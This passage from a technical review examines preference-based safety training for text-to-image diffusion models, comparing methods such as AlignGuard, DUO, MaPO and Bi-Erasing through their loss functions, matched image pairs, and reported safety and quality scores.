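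If this happened with the street scene, the model would become worse at drawing the bloodstained man and also somewhat worse at drawing the clean one. The lost probability would go to other pictures, and the loss doesn't determine which. They could be good pictures of something else or garbage.

Both errors can rise because the same weights process both pictures. Let g_safe be the gradient of the safe picture's error, meaning the direction in which a change of weights raises that error fastest, and let g_unsafe be the same for the unsafe picture. Training moves the weights against g_safe and along g_unsafe. For a small step of size η, and leaving out the common factor that fades, the effect on the safe picture is:

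change in safe error ≈ −η × (‖g_safe‖² − g_safe · g_unsafe)

The product g_safe · g_unsafe is positive when the two gradients point in roughly the same direction. If the product is larger than ‖g_safe‖², the squared length of g_safe, the push away from the unsafe picture outweighs the pull towards the safe one, so the safe error rises.

The formula also gives a more precise reason to use matched pairs. Two pictures of the same man in the same street should produce similar gradients. If the gradients are about equally long, they largely cancel, leaving mainly the difference made by the blood. But the gradient of a squared error tends to grow with the error, so as training raises the error on the unsafe picture, its gradient probably becomes longer and the two cancel less completely. Matching may therefore work well early in training but protect the shared content less later, though Fu and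 colleagues do not test such pairs.

Their remedy is to multiply the rejected picture's gradient by a factor λ, which the program recalculates at every step:

λ = (1 − μ) × ‖g_safe‖² / (g_safe · g_unsafe)

The factor λ never exceeds 1. It equals 1 when the dot product of the gradients is zero or negative, because pushing away from the rejected picture cannot raise the error on the preferred one in that case. The constant μ, between 0 and 1, adds a safety margin. Suppose ‖g_safe‖² is 1 and g_safe · g_unsafe is 1.25. An ordinary step would raise the safe error by 0.25η. With μ = 0, λ is 0.8 and the safe error does not change. With μ = 0.9, the value that Fu and colleagues use with Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, λ is 0.08, which almost eliminates the push away from the rejected picture.

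The program uses gradients with respect to the network's output, which it has already calculated, because computing gradients for all the weights took 72% longer per training step and scored almost the same. The protection is approximate in either case. It holds for very small steps, but a larger step can still raise the error on the preferred picture.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on general preferences and image editing, not on safety. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic. Across five automatic scores, the version with the safeguard beat ordinary Diffusion-DPO in an average of 68% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 55% on Stable Diffusion XL.

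The effect was much larger on FLUX.1-dev, a model with 12 billion parameters. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO lowered its score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the requested objects, from 0.66 to 0.23. With a learning rate a hundred times lower, the score stayed at 0.66, but the model hardly changed. With the safeguard and the original learning rate, the score rose to 0.71.

This may not carry over to safety, partly because much of the benefit may come from making little use of the rejected pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred pictures alone did about as well as Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard (0.2838 against 0.2827 on HPS, a score that predicts human preferences). On Stable Diffusion XL, however, this fine-tuning lowered the score, while Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard raised it. A safety method that makes little use of its unsafe pictures might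 suppress such pictures only weakly.

The other reason is that, with the safeguard, the error on the rejected pictures also fell, as in the last row of the table. This does no harm if the rejected picture is merely less attractive, but if it shows nudity, the model may have become better at drawing it, even though its relative preference for the safe picture has grown.

Neither Liu and colleagues (AlignGuard) nor Park and colleagues (DUO) report the two errors separately, so their results don't show whether either method has the original problem. Both groups add a term to the loss to protect ordinary image generation. Park and colleagues did so after finding that the built-in penalty for moving away from the reference model did not protect it enough.

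### Which prompt goes with the pair?

For what they call the alignment term in AlignGuard's loss, Liu and colleagues attach both pictures to the unsafe prompt:

alignment term = Diffusion-DPO loss for (safe picture preferred, unsafe picture rejected, unsafe prompt)

In the street scene, the network receives a noisy picture of the man in the white shirt with the words "his shirt covered in blood", and training lowers its error on this mismatched combination. It also receives a noisy picture of the bloodstained man with the same words, and training raises its error there. The model gradually stops producing blood in response to those words. Because this teaches the model to ignore part of a prompt, a second loss term pairs the same two pictures with the safe prompt, to protect the model's ability to follow harmless requests.

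The alignment loss can be low even when the model is still more likely to draw the unsafe picture, because the loss measures only the change from the original model. Suppose that, given an unsafe prompt, the original model is 100 times as likely to draw the bloodstained man as the clean one. If training improves the clean picture's odds by a factor of ten, the loss falls considerably, but the bloodstained picture is still ten times as likely. Developers have to generate pictures and check them to find out whether the training has gone far enough.

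DUO relies much less on the prompt. Park and colleagues leave the prompt out of their loss and make the pictures from very short prompts, such as "a man, bleeding" and "a man, in comfort". They also leave the network's cross-attention layers untrained. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt influences the picture through these layers, while the other layers work on the picture itself, for example by relating one region to another.

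If developers train the cross-attention layers, the easiest way to reduce the loss may be to break the link between the word "naked" and bare skin, which leaves the same gap as erasing single words. Keeping those layers fixed is meant to make training change how the network handles visual features instead. But the trained layers still receive information that the prompt has already influenced, so their changes could partly depend on the words.

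DUO trains the layers that handle visual features. Every prompt uses these layers, so changing them can also degrade ordinary pictures, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to preserve the original model's behaviour. They do not report a version of DUO with trained cross-attention layers, which would show how much leaving those layers untrained contributes to its resistance to attack prompts. They also applied DUO to Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, but do not explain which layers they trained there.

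DUO needs few pairs for nudity. Park and colleagues trained on 256. In a separate test, increasing the number of pairs from 64 to 1,024 did not significantly change the balance between safety and preservation. AlignGuard's far larger dataset has to cover hundreds of concepts and the many prompts that describe them.

### Training without a reference model

*Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2024) tried preference training on safe and unsafe pictures in June 2024, a month before DUO. Safety was one of three uses for its method, MaPO, along with artistic style and general preferences. MaPO's main novelty was that it dropped the reference model.

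Hong and colleagues argue that comparison with a reference model causes problems when the pairs are very different from the images that model normally generates. If the model rarely generates images like the preferred ones, a large relative gain can still leave them unlikely, as in the 100-to-1 example. If it is already much more likely to generate the preferred images than the rejected ones, they expect further training to add little.

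MaPO's loss has two parts:

loss = E(safe) + β × [−log σ(T × (φ(safe) − φ(unsafe)))]

E(safe) is the ordinary error in predicting the noise in the preferred picture. T is the number of noise levels, normally 1,000. The function φ = E/(e^E − 1) turns an error into a score: an error of 0 gives 1, an error of 1 gives 0.58, and an error of 3 gives 0.16. The curve flattens as the error grows, so raising an already large error changes the score very little, and the push away from the rejected picture weakens.

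This loss would distinguish between the outcomes in the table, because a rise in the error on the safe picture increases the loss directly, whatever happens to the unsafe one. The constant β sets the weight of the comparison between the pictures, so a larger value makes the rejected picture matter more, rather than holding the model closer to the original as it does in DPO. Hong and colleagues use 0.05. Because this loss needs no reference model, training Stable Diffusion XL with it took 14.5% less time and used 17.5% less peak memory than Diffusion-DPO.

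The safety test used a dataset called Pick-Safety, built from 1,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts that contained "woman", "women", "girl" or "female". GPT-3.5-Turbo reduced each prompt to a plain description of the scene. Stable Diffusion XL generated the preferred picture from that description, and the rejected picture from the same description with "Sexual, nudity, +19 image." added to the front. The dataset therefore covers only sexual content in pictures of women. Because the two pictures in each pair were generated separately, they may also differ in ways unrelated to safety.

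They then gave the trained models prompts from I2P and asked GPT-4o to choose between the pictures. It chose MaPO's picture over Diffusion-DPO's in 87% of comparisons, and over the picture from a model fine-tuned only on the preferred images in 92%. In one sample, from a prompt for a naked woman, only MaPO produced a fully dressed one.

These win rates do not measure how many of MaPO's pictures were still unsafe. GPT-4o also had to judge both which picture was safer and which followed the prompt better, and these criteria conflict when the prompt is unsafe. Hong and colleagues warn that the method does not guarantee perfect screening.

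The reference model is also a doubtful explanation for Diffusion-DPO's poor result. The Diffusion-DPO loss starts at 0.693 however strongly the original model favours the safe picture, so training still increases that preference. The choice of prompt is a simpler explanation. Hong and colleagues describe Pick-Safety as a case where the original model already favours the preferred pictures, which makes sense only if the pairs use the plain descriptions as prompts. Diffusion-DPO would then have learned to avoid nudity when nobody asked for it, but would have had no direct training on requests for nudity.

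Liu and colleagues later kept the reference model, used pairs for both safe and unsafe prompts, and greatly reduced unsafe output from the same Stable Diffusion XL. That fits the simpler explanation but does not prove it, because they also used about fifteen times as many pairs and a much higher learning rate.

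## Why prefer a similar safe picture to a blank or a warning?

The loss works with any picture as the preferred one. Developers could pair the picture of the bloodstained man with a black frame or a warning sign and train the generator the same way, much as language model developers train models to refuse. The argument for a similar safe picture is that the loss compares the generator's errors on the two pictures, so most of what they share drops out of the comparison.

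### What cancels in the loss

The error on a picture is an average over all the numbers that make it up, so it splits neatly by region. Let B be the change in error, since training began, that comes from the man and the street. Let U be the change that comes from the bloodstained shirt in the unsafe picture, and S the change that comes from the clean shirt in the safe one. Then:

d_unsafe = B + U

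d_safe = B + S

d_safe − d_unsafe = S − U

B has disappeared, so only the shirt affects the loss. Now replace the safe picture with a black frame, whose error changes by K:

d_black − d_unsafe = K − B − U

This time B remains, with a minus sign, so the loss falls when the model gets worse at drawing the man and the street. The table shows the loss for β = 500 when one thing changes at a time.

| Change in the model | Loss with matched pair | Loss with black frame |
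|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Error on the blood rises by 0.004 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Error on the man and street rises by 0.004 | 0.693 | 0.127 |
| Error on the man and street falls by 0.004 | 0.693 | 2.127 |

With the black frame, forgetting the street lowers the loss as much as forgetting the blood does, and getting better at streets triples it.

These numbers are illustrative. In a real network the cancellation is only approximate, partly because the pictures don't match exactly outside the shirt. For DUO, Park and colleagues add noise up to three quarters of the way to pure noise and then remove it, so their pairs share a coarse layout but little fine detail. AlignGuard's pairs probably match less well. Liu and colleagues instruct the language model to turn each unsafe prompt into "a very positive statement", which may even be the opposite of the original, so the safe picture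 could show the man at a party instead of just standing in the street.

Even if the two streets were identical, the two values of B might differ slightly, because the network's estimate for one region depends on the rest of the picture, including whether a bloodstained man is standing in the street. The network also uses the same weights for every region, so training can't change how it draws blood without slightly changing how it draws other things.

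Matching removes the pressure to forget the street but adds no pressure to keep it. If the model gets worse at drawing the street in both pictures, the loss for a matched pair stays the same, as the third row of the table shows. Park and colleagues write that unrelated concepts "remain unaffected" because the two pictures differ only in the unsafe concept. That claim is too strong, and they needed an extra loss term to protect ordinary pictures.

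### Black frames and warning signs

Liu and colleagues tested this choice by training three versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The preferred picture was a completely black frame in the first, the unsafe picture with a warning sign placed over it in the second, and AlignGuard's usual safe picture in the third. They measured IP on their own unsafe test prompts and the two quality scores on COCO captions.

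| Preferred picture | IP (lower is safer) | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Black frame | 0.21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Warning sign over the unsafe picture | 0.16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Paired safe picture | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The black frame did worst on all three measures. The sum above would lead us to expect the poor FID, because COCO captions often describe people and streets, which are the kind of content a black frame doesn't cancel. The paper's description suggests that black frames replaced the safe pictures only for unsafe prompts. If they also replaced them in the second loss term, which uses safe prompts, the model would have learned to produce black frames for harmless prompts, and that alone could explain the poor FID.

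The black frame also left more unsafe content, though the reason is less obvious. A uniform black picture may be easy to learn, in which case the error on the preferred picture would fall quickly and widen the gap between the two errors. Since the training push weakens as that gap grows, the push away from the unsafe picture would weaken too early. Without separate figures for the two errors, this remains a guess.

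The warning sign scored slightly better than the paired safe picture on both quality measures, and very close to the untrained model. This also fits the cancellation argument. The picture with the sign is a copy of the unsafe picture, so everything outside the sign cancels almost perfectly, more than it would between two separately drawn pictures. But any blood that the sign leaves uncovered cancels too, so the model learns to add a sign more than to leave out the blood, which may be why the IP stayed at 0.16.

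However, the IP may understate how well the warning sign works. If the trained model draws a bloody scene with a large sign across it, the detectors can still flag the picture, even though a user would recognise it as a refusal. Liu and colleagues do not say how often the trained models produced black frames or signs. They also did not try a sign on a plain background, which would be the closest equivalent of a language model's refusal.

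The comparison covers one model in one laboratory, with one result per choice. With 8,000 test prompts, chance in the testing is a minor concern, but a second training run could give a different IP. The supplement gives AlignGuard's β as 5,000, but in its test of neighbouring values, the model with β = 5,000 has an IP of 0.16 instead of 0.07. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. A single LoRA trained on all seven categories at once also scored 0.16, so the β test may have used that simpler set-up. If the black-frame and warning-sign models used it too, much of their disadvantage would come from the missing safety experts. The version without the second loss term also scored 0.16, even though it kept the paired safe pictures, so the choice of preferred picture is not the only thing that affects IP.

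The supplement also reports that training was most stable with paired safe pictures, but gives no figures. Overall, the result is good evidence against black frames and weaker evidence against warning signs.

### Training towards a blur

*SafeGen* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses another possible target, a blurred copy of the unsafe picture, to try to stop Stable Diffusion from producing sexually explicit pictures whatever the prompt. For the same reason as in DUO, it retrains only the self-attention layers, which do not take in the prompt directly. One of its examples of an indirect prompt, from I2P, relies on the names of adult-film actors.

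According to Park and colleagues, SafeGen's training is supervised, so the network learns to reproduce the blurred picture instead of learning to prefer it to another. Supervised training has no second error to subtract, so the layout that the blurred copy shares with the original does not cancel out, and the network learns every feature of its target, including the blur. Park and colleagues object that this could harm the network's general ability to generate images.

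They did not include SafeGen in their experiments, so they have not tested the objection. Li and colleagues report that SafeGen removed 99.4% of sexual content, more than eight other defences did, and that harmless pictures kept their high fidelity. SafeGen deals only with sexual content, for which a blur is a familiar form of censorship. A blur also has an advantage over a substituted picture, because the user can see that something is missing.

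### Pushing away, pulling towards, or both

Developers could also train without a preferred picture and only push the model away from unsafe ones. Park and colleagues warn that the model would then forget too much, but they don't measure this. *Bi-Erasing* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2025) does measure it, for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.5, although it uses concept erasure instead of preference training. It starts from ESD, an older method that trains the network's noise estimate to point away from an unsafe concept, and compares three versions.

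| Training | Share of attempts that still produced nudity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 14.75 |
| Only towards safe pictures | 0.86 | 16.24 |
| Only away from unsafe pictures | 0.48 | 15.87 |
| Both | 0.57 | 15.48 |

Showing the model safe pictures did very little on its own, and nearly all of the reduction in nudity came from pushing the model away from unsafe pictures. Adding safe pictures to that push improved FID by 0.39 but raised the share of nude pictures from 48% to 57%. Chen and colleagues call the combination a better trade-off, but that depends on how much one values a small gain in FID.

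They expect training without safe pictures to leave "content voids", hollow, washed-out or incoherent areas where nothing has replaced the erased content. This is plausible, but FID is a poor test of it in their main experiments, because they calculate it on COCO captions and the voids should appear mostly in pictures from unsafe prompts. In a separate test of ESD, nudity fell steadily as they strengthened the push away from unsafe content, but FID rose sharply once the strength passed 1. Pushing a model away from unsafe content without giving it a safe target can therefore damage ordinary pictures, at least when the push is strong.

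The full Bi-Erasing method feeds pictures into the network alongside the words. A frozen copy of the original model makes three noise estimates, one guided by an unsafe picture, one guided by a safe picture and one without guidance. The program combines them into two targets:

target for the unsafe picture = unguided − η × (unsafe-guided − unguided)

target for the safe picture = safe-guided + ω × (safe-guided − unguided)

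The constants η and ω set the strength of the push and the pull. The network being trained learns to match both targets, so its estimate points away from the unsafe picture and more strongly towards the safe one. Training begins with the push and gradually increases the pull.

Before the network sees a picture, Bi-Erasing finds the relevant region, such as the woman, and fades the rest to the picture's average colour. In a test on 500 pictures from five prompts, such as "nudity" and "naked woman", adding this mask reduced the share with nudity from 0.32 to 0.18, and FID improved slightly, from 18.92 to 18.46. Matched pairs aim for a similar effect by cancelling out the background that both pictures share. The result supports the idea behind them, that training works better when the unsafe content can be separated from its surroundings.

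The same test suggests that picture guidance is not enough for Bi-Erasing, which, unlike DUO, depends heavily on words. Without training on unsafe words, guidance from both kinds of picture left the share at 0.90, or 0.86 with the mask.

On I2P, the full Bi-Erasing method reduced NudeNet detections from 507 to 80. Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also uses words and pictures but only pushes the model away from unsafe content, left 104 detections and had a slightly worse FID (18.96 against 18.46). When Chen and colleagues attacked the models by altering the prompts, nudity appeared in 63% of cases with Bi-Erasing and 71% with Co-Erasing. Some of this advantage may come from the mask rather than the safe pictures.

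These results don't apply directly to DUO or AlignGuard, where every training step both pushes the model away from the unsafe picture and pulls it toward the safe one. But they do suggest that the pull mainly limits the damage while the push accounts for most of the removal, which is consistent with the cancellation argument.

### Should the model refuse openly?

A similar safe picture has a drawback that none of these scores measures. Someone who asks for a bloodstained shirt gets a clean one, and nothing tells them that the model left out part of what they asked for. An open refusal would tell them, but the research on image generators doesn't seem to contain a sustained argument for it.

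Users who get a safe picture in place of the one they asked for may not realise it is a substitute. A history teacher who asks for a battlefield after the fighting and gets a tidy field with a few resting soldiers may blame the model's quality and try again several times, or may not notice and show the class a sanitised picture. After an open refusal, the teacher would at least know to look elsewhere. Companies can also count refusals to find out which harmless requests they are blocking, whereas a silent substitution looks like any other picture in their records. Software that orders pictures in bulk gets no error message to act on when a picture is substituted.

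The usual argument for a similar safe picture is that a black image is useless. *SafeGuider* (2025) presents a method that steers unsafe prompts towards safe pictures while trying to keep the harmless parts of the request, and contrasts it with filters that reject the prompt and return a black image. Keeping the harmless parts is a good reason to substitute a safe picture when the user cares mainly about those parts, but it doesn't address the objection that the user should know about the change.

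A stronger reply is that many unsafe pictures come from harmless requests, such as Schramowski and colleagues' prompts containing only a nationality and the word "body". A picture of a clothed person meets such a request, and a refusal would be plainly wrong. A model trained on refusal pictures might well refuse anyway, because it would have learned to produce one wherever nudity was likely.

A filter also refuses only when it detects a problem, and in several of the test cases in *SafeGuider*, Stable Diffusion's own safety checker removed no harmful content. Training the generator itself to refuse avoids the need for a separate detector, but in the one available comparison, training it to produce a warning sign left more than twice as much flagged content as training it to produce the paired safe picture.

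Refusing openly might also help attackers. SneakyPrompt, one of the attacks in the DUO experiments, alters a blocked prompt slightly until it gets past the filter, and an explicit refusal makes it easy to tell which attempts have failed. Hiding the refusal probably helps only a little, though, because attackers can see that the substituted picture doesn't contain what they wanted.

A service can offer both a safe picture and a warning by putting a text notice next to the trained generator's substitute. Liu and colleagues recommend combining AlignGuard with a prompt filter such as Latent Guard when a company hosts the model itself, and such a filter could trigger the notice. It would still miss some unsafe prompts, so some substitutions would appear without a notice. People who download and run the model themselves would get no notice unless their software included a filter.

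Another option would be to add a small, fixed mark to every preferred picture in the training pairs. Training picks up consistent differences, so the model should learn to draw the mark along with the safe content. Nobody seems to have tried this. It could fail if the mark appeared on harmless pictures or was missing from altered ones.

### When there is no safe counterpart

The cancellation argument relies on the unsafe picture having an obvious safe version, and not every picture has one. If developers want a model to stop drawing churches, the preferred picture could show a barn, a mosque or an empty hill. Each would teach the model something different, and none is the obvious choice. Patel and colleagues call preference training "ill-defined" for whole classes of objects, and point out that neither DUO nor AlignGuard was tested on them.

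With the preferred picture left out, the preference term in CePU's loss becomes (in the notation used above, but with their own measure of error):

loss = −log σ(β × d_unsafe)

The idea comes from negative preference optimization, a method for making language models forget. The loss falls as the model's error on the church pictures rises, and the pressure to increase that error still weakens as it grows. But there is no similar safe picture to cancel out the shared background, so the loss also falls if the model gets worse at the hills and skies around the churches. A second term has to prevent this by holding the model close to the original on pictures of objects it should still be able to generate. Those pictures need not resemble the church pictures.

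In their tests, this removed all ten target classes and left the model almost as good at the others. A matched pair is therefore not the only way to protect the rest of a picture. But the second term protects only what the developers think to include, while a matched pair covers whatever surrounds the unsafe content.

Chen and colleagues also list the choice of a suitable positive concept as an unsolved problem, and their results for artistic styles illustrate it. They added Bi-Erasing to MACE, an existing erasure method, and measured the gap between how well the model drew the styles it should keep and how well it drew the erased ones. The gap shrank from 2.05 to 1.81. The model drew the kept styles better, but it also recovered more of the erased ones. This weak result is not surprising, since a painter's style has no obvious safe version.

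Some categories of harm have no obvious safe counterpart. To remove violence, Park and colleagues pair "a man, suffering" with "a man, enjoying", which makes some sense, but they also pair "horror" with "comfort", and neither word describes a particular scene. A sample prompt from Liu and colleagues describes bleeding people in a concentration camp. Removing the blood leaves a picture of a concentration camp in which nobody seems to be hurt, and making the scene cheerful would be worse. In cases like this, the substitute can itself be harmful, and an open refusal would probably be better.

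## How far do unsafe images fall, and for which kinds of harm?

In Liu and colleagues' main test, AlignGuard reduced the share of flagged pictures by 66% to 86%, depending on the model and the prompts. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL, then compared each with its original version on three sets of unsafe prompts. A language model wrote the CoProV2 test prompts under the same instructions as the training prompts. People wrote the prompts in I2P and Unsafe Diffusion, so those two sets better show how the method handles requests unlike its training data.

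The comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also included Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image away from unsafe words during generation, and two concept erasure methods, UCE and ESD-u (a version of ESD for broad concepts). The table gives the inappropriate probability (IP).

| Model | Method | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
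| | Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| | ESD-u | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| | UCE | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| | AlignGuard | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | None | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| | AlignGuard | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | None | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| | AlignGuard | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Liu and colleagues give the I2P result for Stable Diffusion 1.5 as 0.08 in their text but 0.11 in their table. The table lists 0.08 for Stable Diffusion XL, so they probably copied the number from the wrong row.

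The detectors still flag 7% of the pictures generated from CoProV2 prompts, barely more than the 6% they flag for harmless COCO captions, so most of the flagged CoProV2 pictures could be false positives. For Unsafe Diffusion prompts, they still flag about one picture in six.

The weaker results on prompts that people wrote don't seem to be due to unfamiliar subjects. When Liu and colleagues also tested 8,000 prompts about 200 concepts that are not in CoProV2, the IP fell from 0.41 to 0.06 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.45 to 0.06 on Stable Diffusion XL. A language model probably wrote these prompts in the same style as the training prompts. If so, AlignGuard works well on new concepts but less well on new ways of writing.

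A small study used 23 volunteers instead of detectors. They rated how strongly they agreed that each picture generated from 35 unsafe prompts was free of gore, sexual content and offensive content. AlignGuard's pictures scored much better than those from the other methods.

### What the other methods had to work with

The comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was uneven. Liu and colleagues gave the three other methods only the names of the seven categories, such as "hate" and "violence", as the concepts to remove, while AlignGuard learned from 15,690 pairs of pictures and prompts covering 723 concepts.

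They did this because the models broke down when they gave the erasure methods all 723 concepts. The IP on CoProV2 fell to 0.10 for ESD-u and 0.02 for UCE, but the pictures had little to do with the prompts (a CLIPScore of 19 for ESD-u and 3 for UCE, against 33.5 for the untrained model). Even then, the detectors flagged 25% of UCE's pictures on I2P, so IP is not very informative once a model has stopped working.

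The test therefore shows that AlignGuard can use a list of concepts long enough to ruin an erased model, but not how well erasure works at its best. Liu and colleagues put the limit for existing methods at about a hundred concepts, so fifty well-chosen words would have been a fairer test than seven.

The unequal conditions of the comparison probably affect the results most on CoProV2, because AlignGuard had trained on thousands of similar prompts. The best competing method's IP is about three times AlignGuard's on CoProV2, compared with 1.7 times on I2P and 1.3 times on Unsafe Diffusion.

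Even AlignGuard's lead on I2P depends on the strength at which Safe Latent Diffusion is run. Liu and colleagues ran it at medium strength. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) ran it at a higher strength on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared it with AlignGuard, which they call by its old name, SafetyDPO. On I2P, the detectors flagged 11.8% of the pictures from Safe Latent Diffusion and 11.4% of those from AlignGuard. AlignGuard had a clearer lead (2.8% against 4.1%) on ViSUv2, a set of prompts that Poppi and colleagues made by rewriting ordinary photo captions around harmful concepts. But they took those concepts from CoPro, as Liu and colleagues did, so AlignGuard had probably trained on most of them.

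Two methods that retrain the text encoder did better than both, so AlignGuard is not the safest method available. On I2P, the detectors flagged 3.9% of the pictures made with DES and 3.5% of those made with ShieldCLIP. Poppi and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because ShieldCLIP is their own method, but their figures for AlignGuard are close to those that Liu and colleagues published (11.4% against 11%, and 8.7% against 8% on Stable Diffusion XL). This agreement is good independent support for AlignGuard's main result.

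### A comparison with DUO

DUO is the method most similar to AlignGuard, but Liu and colleagues left it out of their main test because it could not train on several categories at once. In the supplement, they used DUO's published code to train one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 against violence and another against nudity.

On the violent prompts in CoProV2, the IP fell from 0.54 to 0.25 with DUO's violence model and to 0.09 with AlignGuard. On the sexual prompts, it fell from 0.54 to 0.42 with DUO's nudity model and to 0.07 with AlignGuard. The comparison again favors AlignGuard, which was trained on prompts like those in the test, while DUO learns from pictures of a few simple subjects.

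Liu and colleagues have probably swapped the nudity and violence columns in their I2P results. As printed, DUO's nudity model barely reduces nudity (0.41 to 0.39) but reduces violence considerably (0.25 to 0.16). Poppi and colleagues found that the detectors flagged 42% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures from the violent I2P prompts and 24% of those from the sexual ones, which fits the figures for the untrained model only if the columns are switched. If so, the nudity model lowers nudity from 0.25 to 0.16, and the violence model lowers violence from 0.41 to 0.26. AlignGuard still does better, with 0.06 for nudity and 0.11 for violence.

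### One safety expert for each kind of harm

Liu and colleagues noticed that results got worse as they trained a single LoRA on more concepts. They suspect the task is too complicated, because whether a knife makes a picture unsafe depends on the rest of the scene. Pictures from a single category vary less, so a LoRA trained on one category should more easily learn what makes them violent or sexually explicit.

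Liu and colleagues therefore train seven LoRAs, called safety experts, each on the pairs from one category. Training an expert on a single graphics card takes about 2 hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 18 hours for Stable Diffusion XL. A model could load all seven experts at once, but they might interfere with each other, and running each separately would multiply the computation needed for each image. Liu and colleagues instead combine them into one LoRA the size of a single expert, with a procedure called Co-Merge.

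A LoRA adds a small correction to what the original network computes. Co-Merge treats the LoRA as a collection of neurons, each of which produces one number. Because all the experts have the same structure, the first neuron in the violence expert has a counterpart in each of the others.

Liu and colleagues take 100 unsafe prompts, spread evenly over the categories, and run each through the model with one expert loaded at a time. For each prompt and neuron position, the expert that responds most strongly, regardless of sign, gets one win. The merged LoRA then takes each neuron from the expert with the most wins at that position.

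Here is a made-up example with two experts, three neurons and four prompts. The first two prompts are violent and the last two are sexual, and the table lists the strength of each response in that order.

| Neuron | Violence expert | Sexual-content expert | Wins | Merged LoRA takes the neuron from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 3 to 1 | Violence expert |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | 1 to 3 | Sexual-content expert |
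| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 3.0 | 3 to 1 | Violence expert |

The merged LoRA takes neurons 1 and 3 from the violence expert and neuron 2 from the sexual-content expert, and drops the other three. The third row shows a weakness of counting wins. The sexual-content expert responds very strongly to the last prompt and has the higher average (1.05 against 0.4), but it loses because the violence expert is slightly ahead on the other three prompts.

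The number of prompts hardly matters. With only 10 prompts instead of 100, the merged model's IP was 0.08 instead of 0.07.

### Do the experts specialise?

Co-Merge assumes that different experts store different things in different neurons. To see how much the experts differ, Liu and colleagues tested every expert on every category in CoProV2. For each category, the table compares its own expert with the best-performing expert and the merged LoRA.

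| Category | Untrained | Own expert | Best expert | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.49 | 0.11 | Hate, 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Harassment | 0.48 | 0.16 | Illegal activity, 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Violence | 0.54 | 0.16 | Violence, 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Self-harm | 0.59 | 0.25 | Hate, 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Sexual content | 0.54 | 0.16 | Hate, 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Shocking content | 0.52 | 0.19 | Harassment, 0.16 | 0.08 |
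| Illegal activity | 0.44 | 0.12 | Hate, 0.11 | 0.04 |

Only the hate and violence experts were the best in their own categories. The self-harm expert tied for last on self-harm. Every expert cut the IP by about half or more in every category, including those it wasn't trained on.

Liu and colleagues explain this by overlap between the categories. Pictures of violence and self-harm both contain blood, and the hate category may include sexual slurs, which could be why the hate expert does so well on sexual content. Another possible reason is that the instruction to make the safe prompts very positive was the same for all seven categories, so each expert may have learned much the same lesson, to draw something more cheerful. Either way, the transfer is useful because developers don't have to foresee every kind of harm, but it counts against the idea that the experts work well because each has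 specialised.

The merged LoRA beat all seven experts in all seven categories. It also beat a single LoRA that Liu and colleagues trained on all the data, whose IP ranged from 0.16 to 0.22 across categories. They print its average as 0.16, which can't be right, because only sexual content was that low and even a weighted average would be higher. The plain average is about 0.20, which is worse than the hate expert's 0.14, even though that expert had trained on only one category.

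The single LoRA may also have had less training on each pair. If it had the same 2,000 steps as each expert, it trained on each pair about a seventh as often, and some of the advantage of separate experts would come from their extra training.

### Does the way of merging matter?

Liu and colleagues also merged the same seven experts in four other ways.

| Merging method | How it combines the experts | IP |
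|---|---|---|
| Git Re-Basin | Reorders neurons so that similar ones line up, then averages | 0.30 |
| Task Vectors | Adds up the changes to the weights | 0.25 |
| Model Soups | Averages the weights | 0.14 |
| TIES | Drops small changes and settles conflicts between positive and negative ones | 0.09 |
| Co-Merge | Takes each neuron from the expert with the most wins | 0.07 |

Task Vectors ruined the pictures, most likely because seven corrections added together were too strong. TIES came close to Co-Merge on safety but did more damage to ordinary pictures. Averaging with Model Soups barely affected ordinary pictures, but the detectors flagged twice as many unsafe pictures as with Co-Merge.

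These results suggest a simpler explanation for Co-Merge's success. The merged LoRA may make a larger correction than any of the experts, and this alone could make it safer. Averaging seven different corrections usually produces a weaker correction than any of them, because they partly cancel, whereas Co-Merge tends to choose the neuron with the strongest response at every position.

A test of LoRA size gives similar evidence. The rank of a LoRA determines how many numbers it can use for its corrections. Liu and colleagues use a rank of 4. With a rank of 2, the IP was 0.08, and with ranks of 8 and 16 it was 0.03, though image quality fell somewhat. An IP of 0.03 is half the figure for harmless COCO captions, so the model may have been drawing unusually bland pictures. Scaling up the single LoRA's correction until it was as large as the merged LoRA's could separate the effect of the correction's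 strength from the benefit of merging.

The transfer between categories may help explain why, in the data-size test, training on only a tenth of the pairs lowered the IP to 0.10. A tenth is about 1,570 pairs, or roughly two per concept. If much of what the model learns is general, two examples of each concept may have a large effect. Transfer doesn't explain why the models trained on a quarter or half of the pairs did worse.

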